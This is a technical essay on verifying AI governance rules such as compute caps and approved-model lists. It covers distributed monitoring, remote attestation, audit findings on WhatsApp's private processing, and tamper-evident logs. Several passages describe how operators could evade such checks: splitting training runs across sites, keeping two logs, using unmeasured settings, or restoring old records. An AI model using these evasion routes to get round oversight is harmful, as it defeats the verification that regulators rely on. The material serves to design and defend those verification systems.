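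Some classes of condition take little computation to detect, including stable properties and conditions that require a separate local fact to be true at each site, such as "A is training and B is training". For the second class, a monitor can take the earliest training period at each site and check whether one ended before the other began. If so, the earlier period can't overlap with any later one at the other site either, so the monitor discards it and moves to the next. Each comparison either finds a possible overlap or permanently removes one period, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the records.

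The operator's rules also avoid the case that takes the most computation to check. A breach of the approved-model rule is visible on one machine, a breach of the compute cap is stable, and checking the filing rule requires comparing two events for each model. The rules are hard to check because records may be missing or false, which a faster algorithm would not fix.

### One run, two owners

Suppose the two sites belong to different companies, each with its own monitor, and each company contributes 6 × 10^23 FLOP to one training run. Each monitor records 60% of the cap and reports no breach, but together the companies have used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 20% over the cap. Both monitors worked correctly, because each company's total is the same as if it had trained a smaller model alone.

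The verifier can detect the breach if both companies attach a shared identifier to every job in the same run, because it can then add up computation by identifier instead of by company. This works well for honest companies that have no other reason to compare their totals. Companies that want to cheat can register separate identifiers, and the verifier then needs other evidence that the jobs are connected, such as large transfers between the sites or two finished models with suspiciously similar weights.

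Such a split used to be impractical. In ordinary training, every accelerator works on a share of the data and they combine their results after each step, which requires very fast links. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues described an alternative called DiLoCo, in which each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, this worked as well as combining after every step, with 500 times less communication. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a method of this kind to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (weights), on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). The machines were on three continents, and contributors joined and left during the run. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 6% of the invented operator's cap.

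Two sites training a model together need less bandwidth if they exchange changes less often. As a rough example, a full set of changes to a model with 10^11 parameters, stored in two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. A step that uses 4 million tokens needs 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which takes the two sites together 0.6 seconds at 40% of peak speed. Exchanging the changes after every step would require about 2,700 gigabits per second in each direction. Exchanging them every 500 steps would require 5.3 gigabits per second on average, which an ordinary fibre connection can carry.

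This weakens any scheme that accounts for each site separately. If a rule exempts small sites, an operator has a reason to use many of them, and a hundred sites with 100 accelerators each have as much computing power in total as the invented operator. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips and their supply chain rather than on data centres.

They also consider limits on communication promising. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow outside connection, which could carry the text that users send and receive but not training updates. Such a limit would have to be strict. If a site's 5,000 accelerators each produced 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, its output would be only 0.16 gigabits per second, about a thirtieth of the traffic in the calculation above. But even with a limit that low, two sites could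 train together by combining their changes about every three hours, or about 30 times in a run of three and a half days. The limit's value then depends on how much worse the resulting model would be and how far the sites could compress their updates. Both depend on training methods, which continue to improve.

### Who puts the evidence together

The system has to combine what the separate monitors observe. In a central design, every machine sends its events to one place. Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah (2019), in *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock*, describe this as simple, but point out that it concentrates traffic on one process and that monitoring stops if that process fails. In a decentralised design, the monitors compute the verdict jointly. This design is more complicated to build but can need far fewer messages.

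The case for sending fewer messages comes largely from settings such as cars, where monitoring data shares a connection with safety-critical controls. It is weak for the compute cap, because 10,000 accelerators each sending a 100-byte report every second produce one megabyte per second, which one ordinary server can handle. Confidentiality is a better reason to decentralise, since rival companies or states may refuse to send raw events to a common collector.

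A hierarchical design is a compromise in which a monitor at each site adds up the local counters and sends only totals to the verifier. Each monitor must report a separate total for each run identity, or the verifier cannot identify a run split between sites. A fault in one site monitor also affects the figures for 5,000 accelerators.

Monitors that exchange conclusions instead of raw events can still reveal secrets. *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum, 2018) gives rules for extracting individual facts from another monitor's partial verdict. Suppose a monitor can observe only a and c, and reports that (a ∧ b) ∨ (¬c ∧ d) is false, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The recipient can deduce that a is false and c is true, because otherwise the sender could not have been certain. The paper uses such deductions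 to reduce communication, but a prover with legitimate secrets would regard them as leaks.

### Passing a formula between monitors

*Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) introduced an algorithm with no central collector. Each monitor holds a formula that describes what still has to be true. At every step it replaces the facts it can observe with true or false, simplifies the formula, and carries the remainder forward to the next step. If the formula depends on a fact that only another monitor can observe, the monitor rewrites that fact as a reference to the past and sends the whole formula to a monitor that can resolve it.

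Suppose three sites, A, B and C, must never all work on run r at the same step. The propositions a, b and c mean that the respective site is working on r. The rule is broken if φ = F (a ∧ b ∧ c) becomes true. Each monitor starts with φ and can observe only its own site. The notation b₀ means "b was true at step 0", and so on. In Bauer and Falcone's example trace, a and b are true at step 0, all three are true at step 1, and none is true after that.

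- **Step 0.** Monitor A observes that a is true and is left with (b₀ ∧ c₀) ∨ φ. Monitor B is left with (a₀ ∧ c₀) ∨ φ. Monitor C observes that c is false, so the condition cannot have held at this step, and it keeps φ. A and B send each other their formulas.
- **Step 1.** A fills in a₀ in the formula it received from B and adds the new step, which gives c₀ ∨ (b₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ φ. B similarly obtains c₀ ∨ (a₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ φ, and C obtains (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ φ. The oldest open question for A and B is c₀, so both send their formulas to C. C sends its formula to A.
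- **Step 2.** A fills in a₁ in C's formula, which leaves b₁ ∨ φ, and sends this to B. C finds that c₀ was false and c₁ was true, combines the two formulas it received into (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ φ, and sends that to A.
- **Step 3.** B looks up b₁ and finds that it was true. The formula becomes true, and B reports the breach.

The breach happened at step 1, and the monitors detected it two steps later. They sent seven messages in all, whereas three machines reporting every event to a central monitor would have sent six by the end of step 1. The algorithm does not save messages on a trace this short.

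In Bauer and Falcone's simulations, decentralised monitoring needed fewer messages on average than central monitoring. They tested both designs on 1,000 random formulas with three components, each observing one fact. For the smallest formulas, the central design needed an average of 4.1 messages to reach a verdict and the decentralised design needed 0.98. For the largest formulas tested, the averages were 35.4 and 9.9. The decentralised design reached its verdict between a quarter and just over half a step later on average. The saving was greater on common specification patterns. For rules that something must never happen, the central design averaged 469 messages and the decentralised design 38, again with a delay of about half a step.

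These figures have limited relevance to a data centre. The central design in the comparison sends a message from every component at every step, even if nothing has changed, and a less wasteful central design would narrow the gap. Three components is also a very small system. Bauer and Falcone prove that with n components, a verdict comes at most n steps late. If a formula involved all 10,000 accelerators and each step took one second, that limit would be 2.8 hours, in which time the hypothetical operator could use a tenth of the cap. With one monitor for each of the operator's two sites, the limit is two seconds, which supports using at least one layer of hierarchy.

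Message counts also leave out the size of the messages. Cornebize and Falcone (2014), in *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages*, report that the rewritten formulas keep growing as the trace gets longer and impose a heavy overhead after 100 events. They replace the formulas with an automaton. Each monitor keeps a set of the states a central monitor could be in, based on its own observations so far, and removes states as messages arrive. In the example above, monitor C would rule out a breach at step 0 immediately, while monitor A would have to keep both possibilities. The new algorithm also tolerates long periods without communication, provided the monitors share a global clock.

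Bartocci (2013), in *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems*, objects to another assumption in the original algorithm, that computation and communication take no time. On real hardware, each step has to be long enough for every monitor to observe its events, send its messages and rewrite its formula. Bartocci modelled these delays and applied the model to a networked embedded board. Hourly or daily reports from a data centre would leave plenty of time for these tasks, so timing seems a much smaller obstacle in AI governance than in a car.

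### Monitors that fail, and monitors that lie

Audrito, Damiani and colleagues observe in *On Distributed Runtime Verification by Aggregate Computing* (2019) that research on distributed monitoring has mostly considered a fixed set of participants with fixed connections, and that schemes based on broadcasting ignore message loss. A training run like INTELLECT-1 doesn't fit these assumptions, because contributors come and go, machines can crash and networks can lose messages.

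Some of these faults are easy to handle for the compute cap. If each report contains the accelerator's total so far, the next report makes up for a lost one. If each report contained only the work done since the last one, a lost report would leave the verifier's total permanently too low. The verifier should also keep the highest reading from each accelerator, so that a duplicate or late report changes nothing. El-Hokayem and Falcone apply the same principle when they combine their monitors' memories, using an operation that gives the same result even if messages are repeated or arrive out of order.

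A machine that stops reporting is harder to interpret. Lamport points out that failure has meaning only in relation to physical time, since without a deadline a crashed machine looks the same as a slow one. The verifier can set a deadline and assume the worst about any machine that misses it. If the operator's first site goes silent for an hour, the verifier adds 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP to the run, which is the most that 5,000 accelerators could have done and 1.8% of the cap. A dishonest operator therefore gains nothing by disconnecting the site, while an honest operator with reliable equipment loses little. After about 56 hours of silence, the computation assumed for that site would equal the whole cap.

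When monitors can crash and messages can take arbitrarily long, a monitor that waits for the others might wait forever. Each monitor therefore has to give an opinion based on what it has received so far, and these opinions may differ. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers proved in 2014 that "true" and "false" are not enough for some properties. The monitors need a larger set of possible opinions so that the combination they give identifies the correct verdict. The number required can grow with the number of monitors, so the three verdicts used for a single trace are not always enough either. A verifier that can enforce reporting deadlines can largely avoid this problem by waiting for the deadline before it decides. The result matters more for monitors that must act within seconds, such as devices that halt a run.

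False reports are a different kind of fault. Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum explicitly assume that no process is malicious, and Dorosty and colleagues assume that nobody drops, corrupts or tampers with messages. Byzantine fault tolerance lets a group of machines agree on a result even if some of them send arbitrary false messages. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that, without signatures, this works as long as fewer than a third of the machines are faulty. A simpler method, which Bartocci includes as an option, is to run 2k + 1 copies of a monitor and take a majority vote, which corrects up to k wrong answers.

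Both methods need most of the machines to report correctly, and the usual reason to expect this is that machines fail independently. If each of three monitors gives a wrong answer 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if one operator controls all three, it can make them all give the same false answer, and voting doesn't catch the lie. A Byzantine protocol with 10,000 participants can tolerate 3,333 that report falsely, but the hypothetical operator owns all 10,000 machines. The two companies in the split run aren't independent either, because both know about the breach and have the same reason to hide it.

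Spreading the monitors among several owners restores some independence. With two rival states, however, each would presumably trust only its own monitor, and a tied vote can't settle a disagreement. A third party trusted by both states could break the tie, but agreeing on one is a diplomatic problem rather than a technical one. Fault tolerance still helps protect the verifier's own equipment against ordinary breakdowns.

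Voting may also be the wrong model for reporting a breach. A single honest monitor is enough if its alarm comes with evidence that anyone can check, even if every other monitor reports no breach. But that monitor must be able to observe the breach, and any monitor inside the operator's data centres runs on hardware that the operator controls. The verifier therefore needs a way to establish which software is running on that hardware before relying on the monitor's reports.

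## Attestation: proving which software was loaded

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a verifier elsewhere which software it started with. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the operator cannot read, and the verifier compares the hash with the one it expected. This works only if the manufacturer built the chip as described and nobody has copied or extracted its keys. Rival states would have reason to doubt both conditions, but attestation has gaps even when they hold, and those gaps are easier to find if we first assume that the hardware is sound.

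### The steps of an attestation

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, since revised) describes how attestation works on servers with AMD processors. Suppose one of the hypothetical operator's servers works the same way.

1. AMD fuses a unique secret into each processor. The processor combines it with the version numbers of its firmware (its built-in software) to make a signing key, and AMD certifies the matching public key. A processor with outdated firmware therefore cannot sign with the key for the latest version.
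2. The server starts in stages, and each stage goes through a hash check before it runs, a process called measured boot. The processor first hashes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. That file system contains the expected hash of the next one and checks it, and the chain continues up to the application.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
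4. Software on the server creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the processor for a report. The processor signs a report containing the boot hash, the firmware versions, and further hashes that cover the nonce and the new public key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and AMD's certificates, confirms that the nonce is its own, rejects firmware below a minimum version, and looks for the boot hash on a list of accepted releases.

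Without the nonce, the operator could attest once with approved software and present the same report for months while running something else. The public key stops the operator from forwarding the verifier's challenge to a server running approved software and then handling the real requests on another. Only the attested software holds the private key, so no other software can take part in the encrypted session that follows.

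Some chips collect the boot hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. Each new component changes the register by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component)),

where H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order. If the operator inserts a component of its own, the hash enters the register before the component runs, and the component cannot remove it without restarting the machine.

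### From a hash to readable code

A hash shows only whether two pieces of software are identical. To find out what the software does, the verifier has to connect the hash to source code that people can read. The verifier can compile the source and compare hashes, but compilation often inserts dates, file paths and other details of the machine, so two honest people can get different hashes from the same source. A reproducible build removes these differences by fixing every compiler, library and script in advance.

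Full reproducibility is still uncommon, according to Gloria Z. A common substitute is a trusted builder, such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the source on its own machines and signs a statement linking the source to the finished program. The verifier then relies on the builder instead of repeating the build. An operator can also publish the finished program without the source. Specialists can still examine it, though more slowly and with more risk of missing something than if they had the source.

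An AI company may refuse to publish either, because its serving software contains trade secrets. A regulator could still receive the source in confidence, compile it and keep the hash, but the public would have to trust the regulator's reading of the code.

### Confidential virtual machines and accelerators

Cloud companies usually run software in virtual machines, which imitate complete computers. A program called the hypervisor runs several of them on one server and can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and blocks attempts to move parts of the memory or replace them with older copies. The cloud company can still shut down the virtual machine or disconnect it from the network, but it can't read the data or alter the program from outside.

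Older TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed specially written software. Confidential virtual machines run ordinary software, and both AMD and Intel support them. This is a large part of why AI companies have started to use TEEs.

The processor's report doesn't cover the accelerators, which have their own firmware and memory. Nvidia's H100 GPU therefore has a confidential mode with its own chip key, measured boot and signed report. The verifier also has to confirm that the two reports come from the same server. Otherwise the operator could present a good report from one GPU while running the workload on another.

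Meta makes this connection inside the virtual machine. As the machine boots, it requests the GPU's report, compares it with reference values from Nvidia, and shuts down if they differ. The boot hash covers the code that does this, so if a verifier accepts the hash, the check must have taken place. The virtual machine and the GPU then set up an encrypted channel for all traffic between them.

*OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype on Intel processors and H100 GPUs, uses an outside service that checks both reports and signs a single token covering them and the server's public key. A server with several GPUs needs another safeguard, because the operator could attest some GPUs and run the request on others. The confidential-computing vendor Prem describes a router that keeps each session on the GPUs the user attested.

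The overhead per request appears modest. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, *OpenPcc* added less than 10% to the time the GPU needed to process a request, not counting the slowdown from the confidential hardware itself. Attestation added a few milliseconds per request, but only because the system reused each token for many requests. A reused token describes the server as it was when the token was new, so reusing tokens for longer reduces the overhead but gives the verifier older evidence.

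### A service on thousands of machines

The hypothetical operator has 1,250 servers if each holds eight accelerators. A single unattested server on a request's route is enough to expose the data or substitute another model.

Meta requires attestation for every connection between servers that process user data. Each kind of server has a policy on which others it accepts, so the server that receives requests will connect only to approved releases of the server that runs the model. In Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a server receives a credential after it passes attestation, and servers check each other's credentials before connecting. The user's phone checks only the first server and relies on that server to check the next.

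Credentials scale better than having every pair of servers attest each other. With 1,250 servers, there would be about 780,000 pairs to attest, whereas issuing credentials takes 1,250 checks. But the issuer can admit any server, so an outside verifier would also have to attest the issuer and know which hashes it accepts. Google's servers, for example, compare attestations with Google's internal reference values.

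The links between accelerators are a weaker point. On Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the NVLink connections between GPUs carry unencrypted data. Meta argues that the speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment to tap them partly reduce the risk. It is still evaluating solutions as new hardware becomes available that can encrypt the links, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Ordinary training would strain encrypted links much more than these services do, because it uses far more accelerators, which exchange data after every step.

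The servers in such a service change all the time. A new server has to pass attestation before it receives user data or the key that decrypts the model's weights. A server that crashes loses its keys with its memory, so it has to attest again when it restarts. To update the software, Meta starts virtual machines with the new release, moves traffic to them and shuts down the old ones. A verifier must therefore accept at least two releases during an update, and needs a way to stop accepting the old one.

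Meta withdraws software releases using expiry dates and a revocation list. Its base system image expires after some weeks and its models after some months. Meta publishes the revocation list every three hours, but each signed copy stays valid for 24 hours, so a server that withheld the newest list could presumably keep using a withdrawn release for most of a day. At peak speed, the invented operator performs 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP in a day, 86% of the compute cap, so a verifier withdrawing a training program would need a much shorter validity period for the list.

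Expiry dates also require a clock that the operator can't set back, as does the filing rule. AMD's processors give a confidential virtual machine a counter of elapsed time that the hypervisor cannot influence, and Meta's software sets it at boot from an authenticated time service.

### Private inference as a precedent

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil aim to convince users of their private inference services that the company can't read users' data, but the roles are the same as in governance. The company is the prover, and the user's device is the verifier.

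Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers run only code that Apple has signed in advance, and nobody can add code while they run. Apple records the hashes of every release in a public log, and a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested hashes match an entry in the log. Apple also publishes the finished programs, normally within 90 days, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools for starting a release on a Mac and examining it. A bad release would leave permanent evidence in the log, but outsiders might not be able to examine the release itself for three months.

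In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rely on chips from at least two independent makers. Apple also requires that outsiders be able to inspect the software outside the confidential virtual machine, and Google Cloud has helped write an open-source version of that software for this purpose. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

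Google's own service publishes the hashes of its programs before they handle traffic. When the service launched in November 2025, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence itself, though Google listed such inspection as a future feature. The security firm NCC Group began reviewing the architecture and selected components in spring 2025. The findings in its *Public Report* (2025) included two flaws that could let an attacker overload the service and a timing attack that could reveal who had sent a request. According to NCC Group, Google acknowledged all three and regarded the timing attack as a theoretical risk.

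WhatsApp's service registers each release with Cloudflare, an outside company that signs and timestamps its hash. Meta makes the programs available to eligible researchers, but keeps the models and their standing instructions private and logs only their hashes. Outsiders can therefore tell that Meta has changed its model without learning anything about the new one. Users can export a record of their requests that includes the attestation reports, so they have evidence that Meta cannot later withdraw.

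Tinfoil, a smaller company, includes the hash of a configuration file in the boot measurement. According to Gloria Z, a small program then runs before anything else, enforces the settings in that file, collects the GPUs' reports and adds the results to the processor's report.

*OpenPcc* compares several designs, including those of Apple and Google, and finds that outsiders can't rebuild either company's production software from source. It also objects that both companies control the hardware keys used to attest their own services, although its comparison table gives Google the top rating for separating control of the keys from operation of the service. Apple's use of chips from independent makers partly answers this objection for the servers in Google's data centres.

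Apple, Google and Meta send requests to these services through relays run by other companies, so that the servers can't identify the user and nobody can direct a particular person to a compromised machine. This would be especially useful to an inspector posing as a user, because the operator would find it hard to route inspections only to servers running the declared software.

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's design

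Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. The review took 12 weeks of work and produced 28 findings, eight of them high severity, according to Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). NCC Group separately reviewed the service and reported another 21, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Some findings were only informational, but Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four that would have let an attacker defeat the protection while attestation still passed.

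Two of the four involved data that the boot hash did not cover. The virtual machine read a file of settings after taking the measurement, and one setting makes Linux load an extra library into every program. A malicious employee could have used it to insert code that copied users' messages, without changing the hash. The machine also accepted tables describing the attached hardware from the hypervisor without measuring them. A false table could have declared a fake device and given it access to protected memory.

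The other two were mistakes in how the verifier checked the report. WhatsApp's software read the firmware version from the body of the report instead of from AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could have reported an up-to-date version. The report also contained no nonce, so an attacker who once stole a report and its keys could have reused them indefinitely to run a false server anywhere.

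Meta fixed all four problems. It now restricts the settings to safe characters and rejects dangerous ones, checks the hardware tables during boot, takes the firmware version from the certificate, and includes the user's nonce in every report. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 findings and partly resolved four. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unresolved and gave an explanation for each. The software was still not fully reproducible.

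Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in the implementation, not the idea of TEEs, and that other projects would probably repeat them. Meta wanted its design to work and paid experts to attack it, but an operator that wanted to break a declared constraint could deliberately leave the same mistakes in place. A verifier would need an equally thorough audit to find them.

### What a valid report leaves open

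Even without mistakes of this kind, a report can be genuine and recent while the service breaks the rule.

A setting is unmeasured if changing it leaves the attestation report the same. A verifier can test this by starting the system twice, changing only that setting, and comparing the reports. For the approved-model rule, relevant settings include the location of the weights file, any switch that turns off logging, and the address to which the server forwards requests it can't handle. If the forwarding address is unmeasured, an attested server could send every request to an unattested server running another model.

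A program can also change after loading. The boot hash describes the software at startup, but an attacker who gains control of the kernel can replace programs or settings later. The operator is well placed to try this because it can send its own service any request, including one designed to exploit a bug. Apple and Meta leave out tools that would let staff log in or run new commands, and Meta loads each application only once per boot. Meta also restarts its virtual machines regularly, which limits how long a successful attack can last.

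A correct hash can show that a required program was loaded, but not that the service uses it. Suppose the verifier requires a program that logs every request. The server can load that program and produce the correct hash while the service sends its answers by a route that bypasses it. One solution is to give the logging program the only key that can encrypt answers for users, so that users couldn't read an answer that bypassed it. The verifier would still have to read the code to confirm that no other program can obtain the key.

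A hash can fail to identify the model in use. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed hashing scheme lets two models with different behaviour share a hash, even if the hash function itself is sound. For example, if the scheme hashes the weights as one long list of numbers, without the dimensions and order of the layers, the same list can describe two different networks. If the server hashes the weights file and then rounds the numbers so the model needs fewer computing resources, the hash identifies the file on disk rather than the model in use. The scheme should cover the weights, the structure, any later conversion, and any smaller set of weights that the server adds.

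Finally, the approved code may itself break the rule. For example, a program might check each model against the list unless the file name ends in a certain word. Attestation would correctly show that the server had loaded this program, but someone would have to read the code to find the exception. Inference software is large and changes often, so each review takes a lot of work and is soon out of date. Keeping the checking code small and separate would help, as long as the other code could not bypass it.

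### Evidence from the running program

Run-time attestation is meant to narrow the gap between what a server loaded and what it later does. The simplest kind extends measured boot. Linux can hash each program file just before it runs and add the result to the register, so a program started days after boot appears in the next report. This adds little overhead, but the verifier has to recognise every hash on a growing list, and the report doesn't show changes to a program already in memory.

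A more detailed method is to certify individual steps of the work. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025) describes software from EQTY Lab that records which data and code each step used and which machine ran it. This adds about 10% to the computation. Morrison works for EQTY Lab, and the 10% figure comes from a demonstration on one medical-imaging model. For the invented operator, an extra 10% would take the output of 1,000 accelerators.

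Control-flow attestation records the route that execution takes through a program. A program consists of blocks of instructions with jumps between them, and a monitor updates a running hash at each jump:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ bᵢ),

where bᵢ identifies the block that runs next. The verifier compares the final hash with those of the permitted routes, and so can detect an attacker who makes approved code run in an order its author never intended. Abera and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 with a system called C-FLAT, which they tried on the controller of a syringe pump. The monitor has to act at every jump, so the slowdown grows with the number of jumps. A hardware version in 2017 avoided the slowdown but needed extra circuits in the processor.

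A syringe pump has a small program with few possible routes. Twenty independent yes/no choices already allow about a million routes, and an inference server with a full operating system has far more than any verifier could list. Control-flow attestation is also poorly suited to checking the approved-model rule, because a typical language model performs the same sequence of operations whatever its weights are. A model retrained not to refuse requests could therefore produce exactly the same record as the original. The method seems more promising for a small component that the rest of the system depends on, such as the program that counts training computation.

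### The approved-model rule and the compute cap

To enforce the approved-model rule, the server's software would hash the model as it loads, refuse any model not on the list, and include the hash in its report. Hashing a 200-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds and happens once per start. If the evaluator tests the model in a confidential virtual machine that reports the same hash, the filing office can also confirm that the tests and the service used the same model.

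A valid report then shows that the server at the other end of this connection loaded a listed model and checks the list as the verifier requires. It doesn't show whether the operator also runs an unreported virtual machine with another model on the same server. Private inference suggests a partial solution, which is for customers' software to refuse to connect without a valid report. An unreported server then can't serve those customers, though the operator's own staff and customers who have agreed to skip the check could still use it. The verifier would also have to inspect the customers' software, since the operator may have written it, as Meta does with the WhatsApp app that checks Meta's servers.

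Enforcing the compute cap requires an attested training program that counts the computation used. The program could accept only new random weights, with a count of zero, or saved weights with a count signed by another attested copy of the program. It would add the computation for each step and stop at 10^24 FLOP. This would prevent an operator from evading the cap by splitting a run in two, because a second job that starts from weights already trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP would stop after another 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

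The program would also have to encrypt the weights whenever it saved them, and release the key only to other attested programs. Otherwise the operator could copy the weights to an ordinary server and train them further without the training being counted. This would heavily restrict a company whose researchers want to examine and modify their own models every day.

Confidential mode removes one independent check on the count. Nvidia's GPUs contain performance counters that record low-level activity and could help estimate how much work a chip has done. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the rest of the server from accessing these counters because they can reveal secrets. The verifier therefore depends on the attested program's own figures, supported at most by coarse measurements such as power draw. The count also excludes accelerators that never run the attested program, even if they are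 training a model at full speed.

The count also has to survive a restart. A confidential virtual machine loses its memory when it stops, so the program must save its records on disks that the operator controls. The operator can't change a signed record, but it can delete the latest one and give the program an older one. This matters little for the compute cap, because the older count comes with the older weights. But with a yearly limit on all training, restoring last month's record would erase a month of computation from the total. Signatures can't prevent this, because the old record is genuine, so someone other than the operator must hold evidence that a newer one exists.

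## Records that cannot be rewritten, and random checks on them

To stop an operator from restoring an old record, a verifier needs only the new record's cryptographic hash, typically 32 bytes long, rather than a full copy. The operator hands over this hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, when it makes the record. If the verifier later asks to see the record, it hashes what it receives and compares the two hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash, so only the original will match.

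The operator adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveals the number only along with the record. Otherwise, the verifier could work out the contents of a short record from its hash. If the record contained only the name of one of 20 approved models, the verifier could hash all 20 names and see which one matches.

A commitment fixes a record whether or not the record is true. The operator could log a training run as customer service and hand over the hash of that entry, but it can't change the entry once the verifier starts asking questions.

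### From one hash to a tree

If each of the invented operator's 10,000 accelerators produces one record a minute, the operator makes 5.3 billion records a year. A hash chain, built up one record at a time like the register of boot hashes in an attestation, lets it commit to all of them with a single hash. For four records e₁ to e₄, the chain is

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃), h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄).

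A verifier that holds h₄ can detect any later change, deletion or insertion. But to check e₂ against h₄, it needs h₁, e₂ and every later record up to e₄. In December, checking a record from January could involve billions of other records.

A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, avoids this by hashing the records in pairs:

- a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)
- u = H(a ‖ b), v = H(c ‖ d)
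- R = H(u ‖ v)

The operator hands over only the root, R. To prove later that e₃ is in the tree, it sends e₃, d and u. The verifier hashes e₃ to get c, combines c with d to get v, combines u with v, and checks that the result is R. This is an inclusion proof, and it reveals only hashes of the other three records. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record among 5.3 billion needs 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

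The tree can also show that a growing log has kept its old entries. Suppose the verifier received u when the log had two records and R when it had four. The operator sends v, and the verifier checks that H(u ‖ v) equals R. If it does, the first two records are unchanged. An operator that restores last month's log can't pass this check, because the verifier already holds the root of a longer log.

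The operator can still rewrite any record it has not yet committed to. If it sends a root every hour, it has up to an hour to alter its latest records, and in that time it can perform 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP at peak speed.

### Two observers and two logs

An operator could also keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show them to different people. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a server with 10 units of storage to lend. It lends eight to one client and five to another, and keeps a separate log for each. Neither log shows anything wrong, so the clients can discover the problem only by comparing what they received. An operator under a yearly training limit could similarly record half its training in a log for its own government and half in a log for a foreign inspector.

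To remedy this, the operator signs each root together with the number of records it covers. If the two observers hold different signed roots for the same number of records, they can prove to anyone that the operator kept two logs.

Public transparency logs make this comparison easier by publishing the roots. The largest example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates, built as Merkle trees. Since 2018, Chrome has required each new certificate to come with signed promises from logs to include it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, although the logs don't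 stop a company from issuing a false one. A dishonest log could show different trees to different people, so Chrome requires promises from logs run by different operators.

An AI operator would not want to publish its records, but it could publish the roots, and anyone could then keep a copy. The roots also have to reach the verifier. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that monitoring devices on a data centre's cables could sign the roots of a related kind of tree, so the verifier would notice if the prover withheld hashes in transit.

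### PeerReview: a log that can convict a machine

PeerReview combines a hash chain with a procedure for checking whether a machine misbehaved. Each machine logs every message it sends or receives, along with occasional snapshots of its state. When it sends a message, it attaches a signed statement of the new log entry's number and hash. The recipient logs the message and returns its own signed statement. Neither side can later deny the exchange, and a machine can't fake an incoming message because it would need the sender's signature.

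Every machine has a few others as witnesses, which receive copies of its signed statements. From time to time, a witness takes the earliest and latest of these statements and requests all the log entries between them. If the entries don't form one chain that contains every hash the machine signed, the machine has altered its log or kept two. The witness then starts a reference copy of the software from a snapshot, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones. Correct software must give the same output for the same input, so any difference shows that the machine did not run the software correctly. The signed statement and the relevant part of the log are evidence that any other machine can check.

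A machine that does not answer a demand may only be slow, so the other machines label it "suspected" rather than proven to have misbehaved, and stop dealing with it until it responds.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file system, an email service that ran on its users' own computers, and a video stream that viewers passed on to one another. In the email test, three machines falsely reported that a stored item didn't exist, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer. In a video test with 100 viewers, a viewer who refused to pass anything on soon lost access to the stream. A viewer who passed data on only when challenged still received most of the video, but had to send more data than if they had cooperated.

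The overhead was considerable. With two witnesses per server, the file system could handle only about a third as many requests, since each server also had to replay the work of two others. With five witnesses, each machine's email traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Each machine's email log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour, or about 125 gigabytes a year.

The number of witnesses needed depends on how many machines might be faulty. If each machine independently has a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that all ten witnesses of a given machine are faulty is 0.1^10, and the chance that this happens to any of 10,000 machines is about one in a million. Faults among the hypothetical operator's 10,000 machines are not independent, so the verifier has to provide the witnesses.

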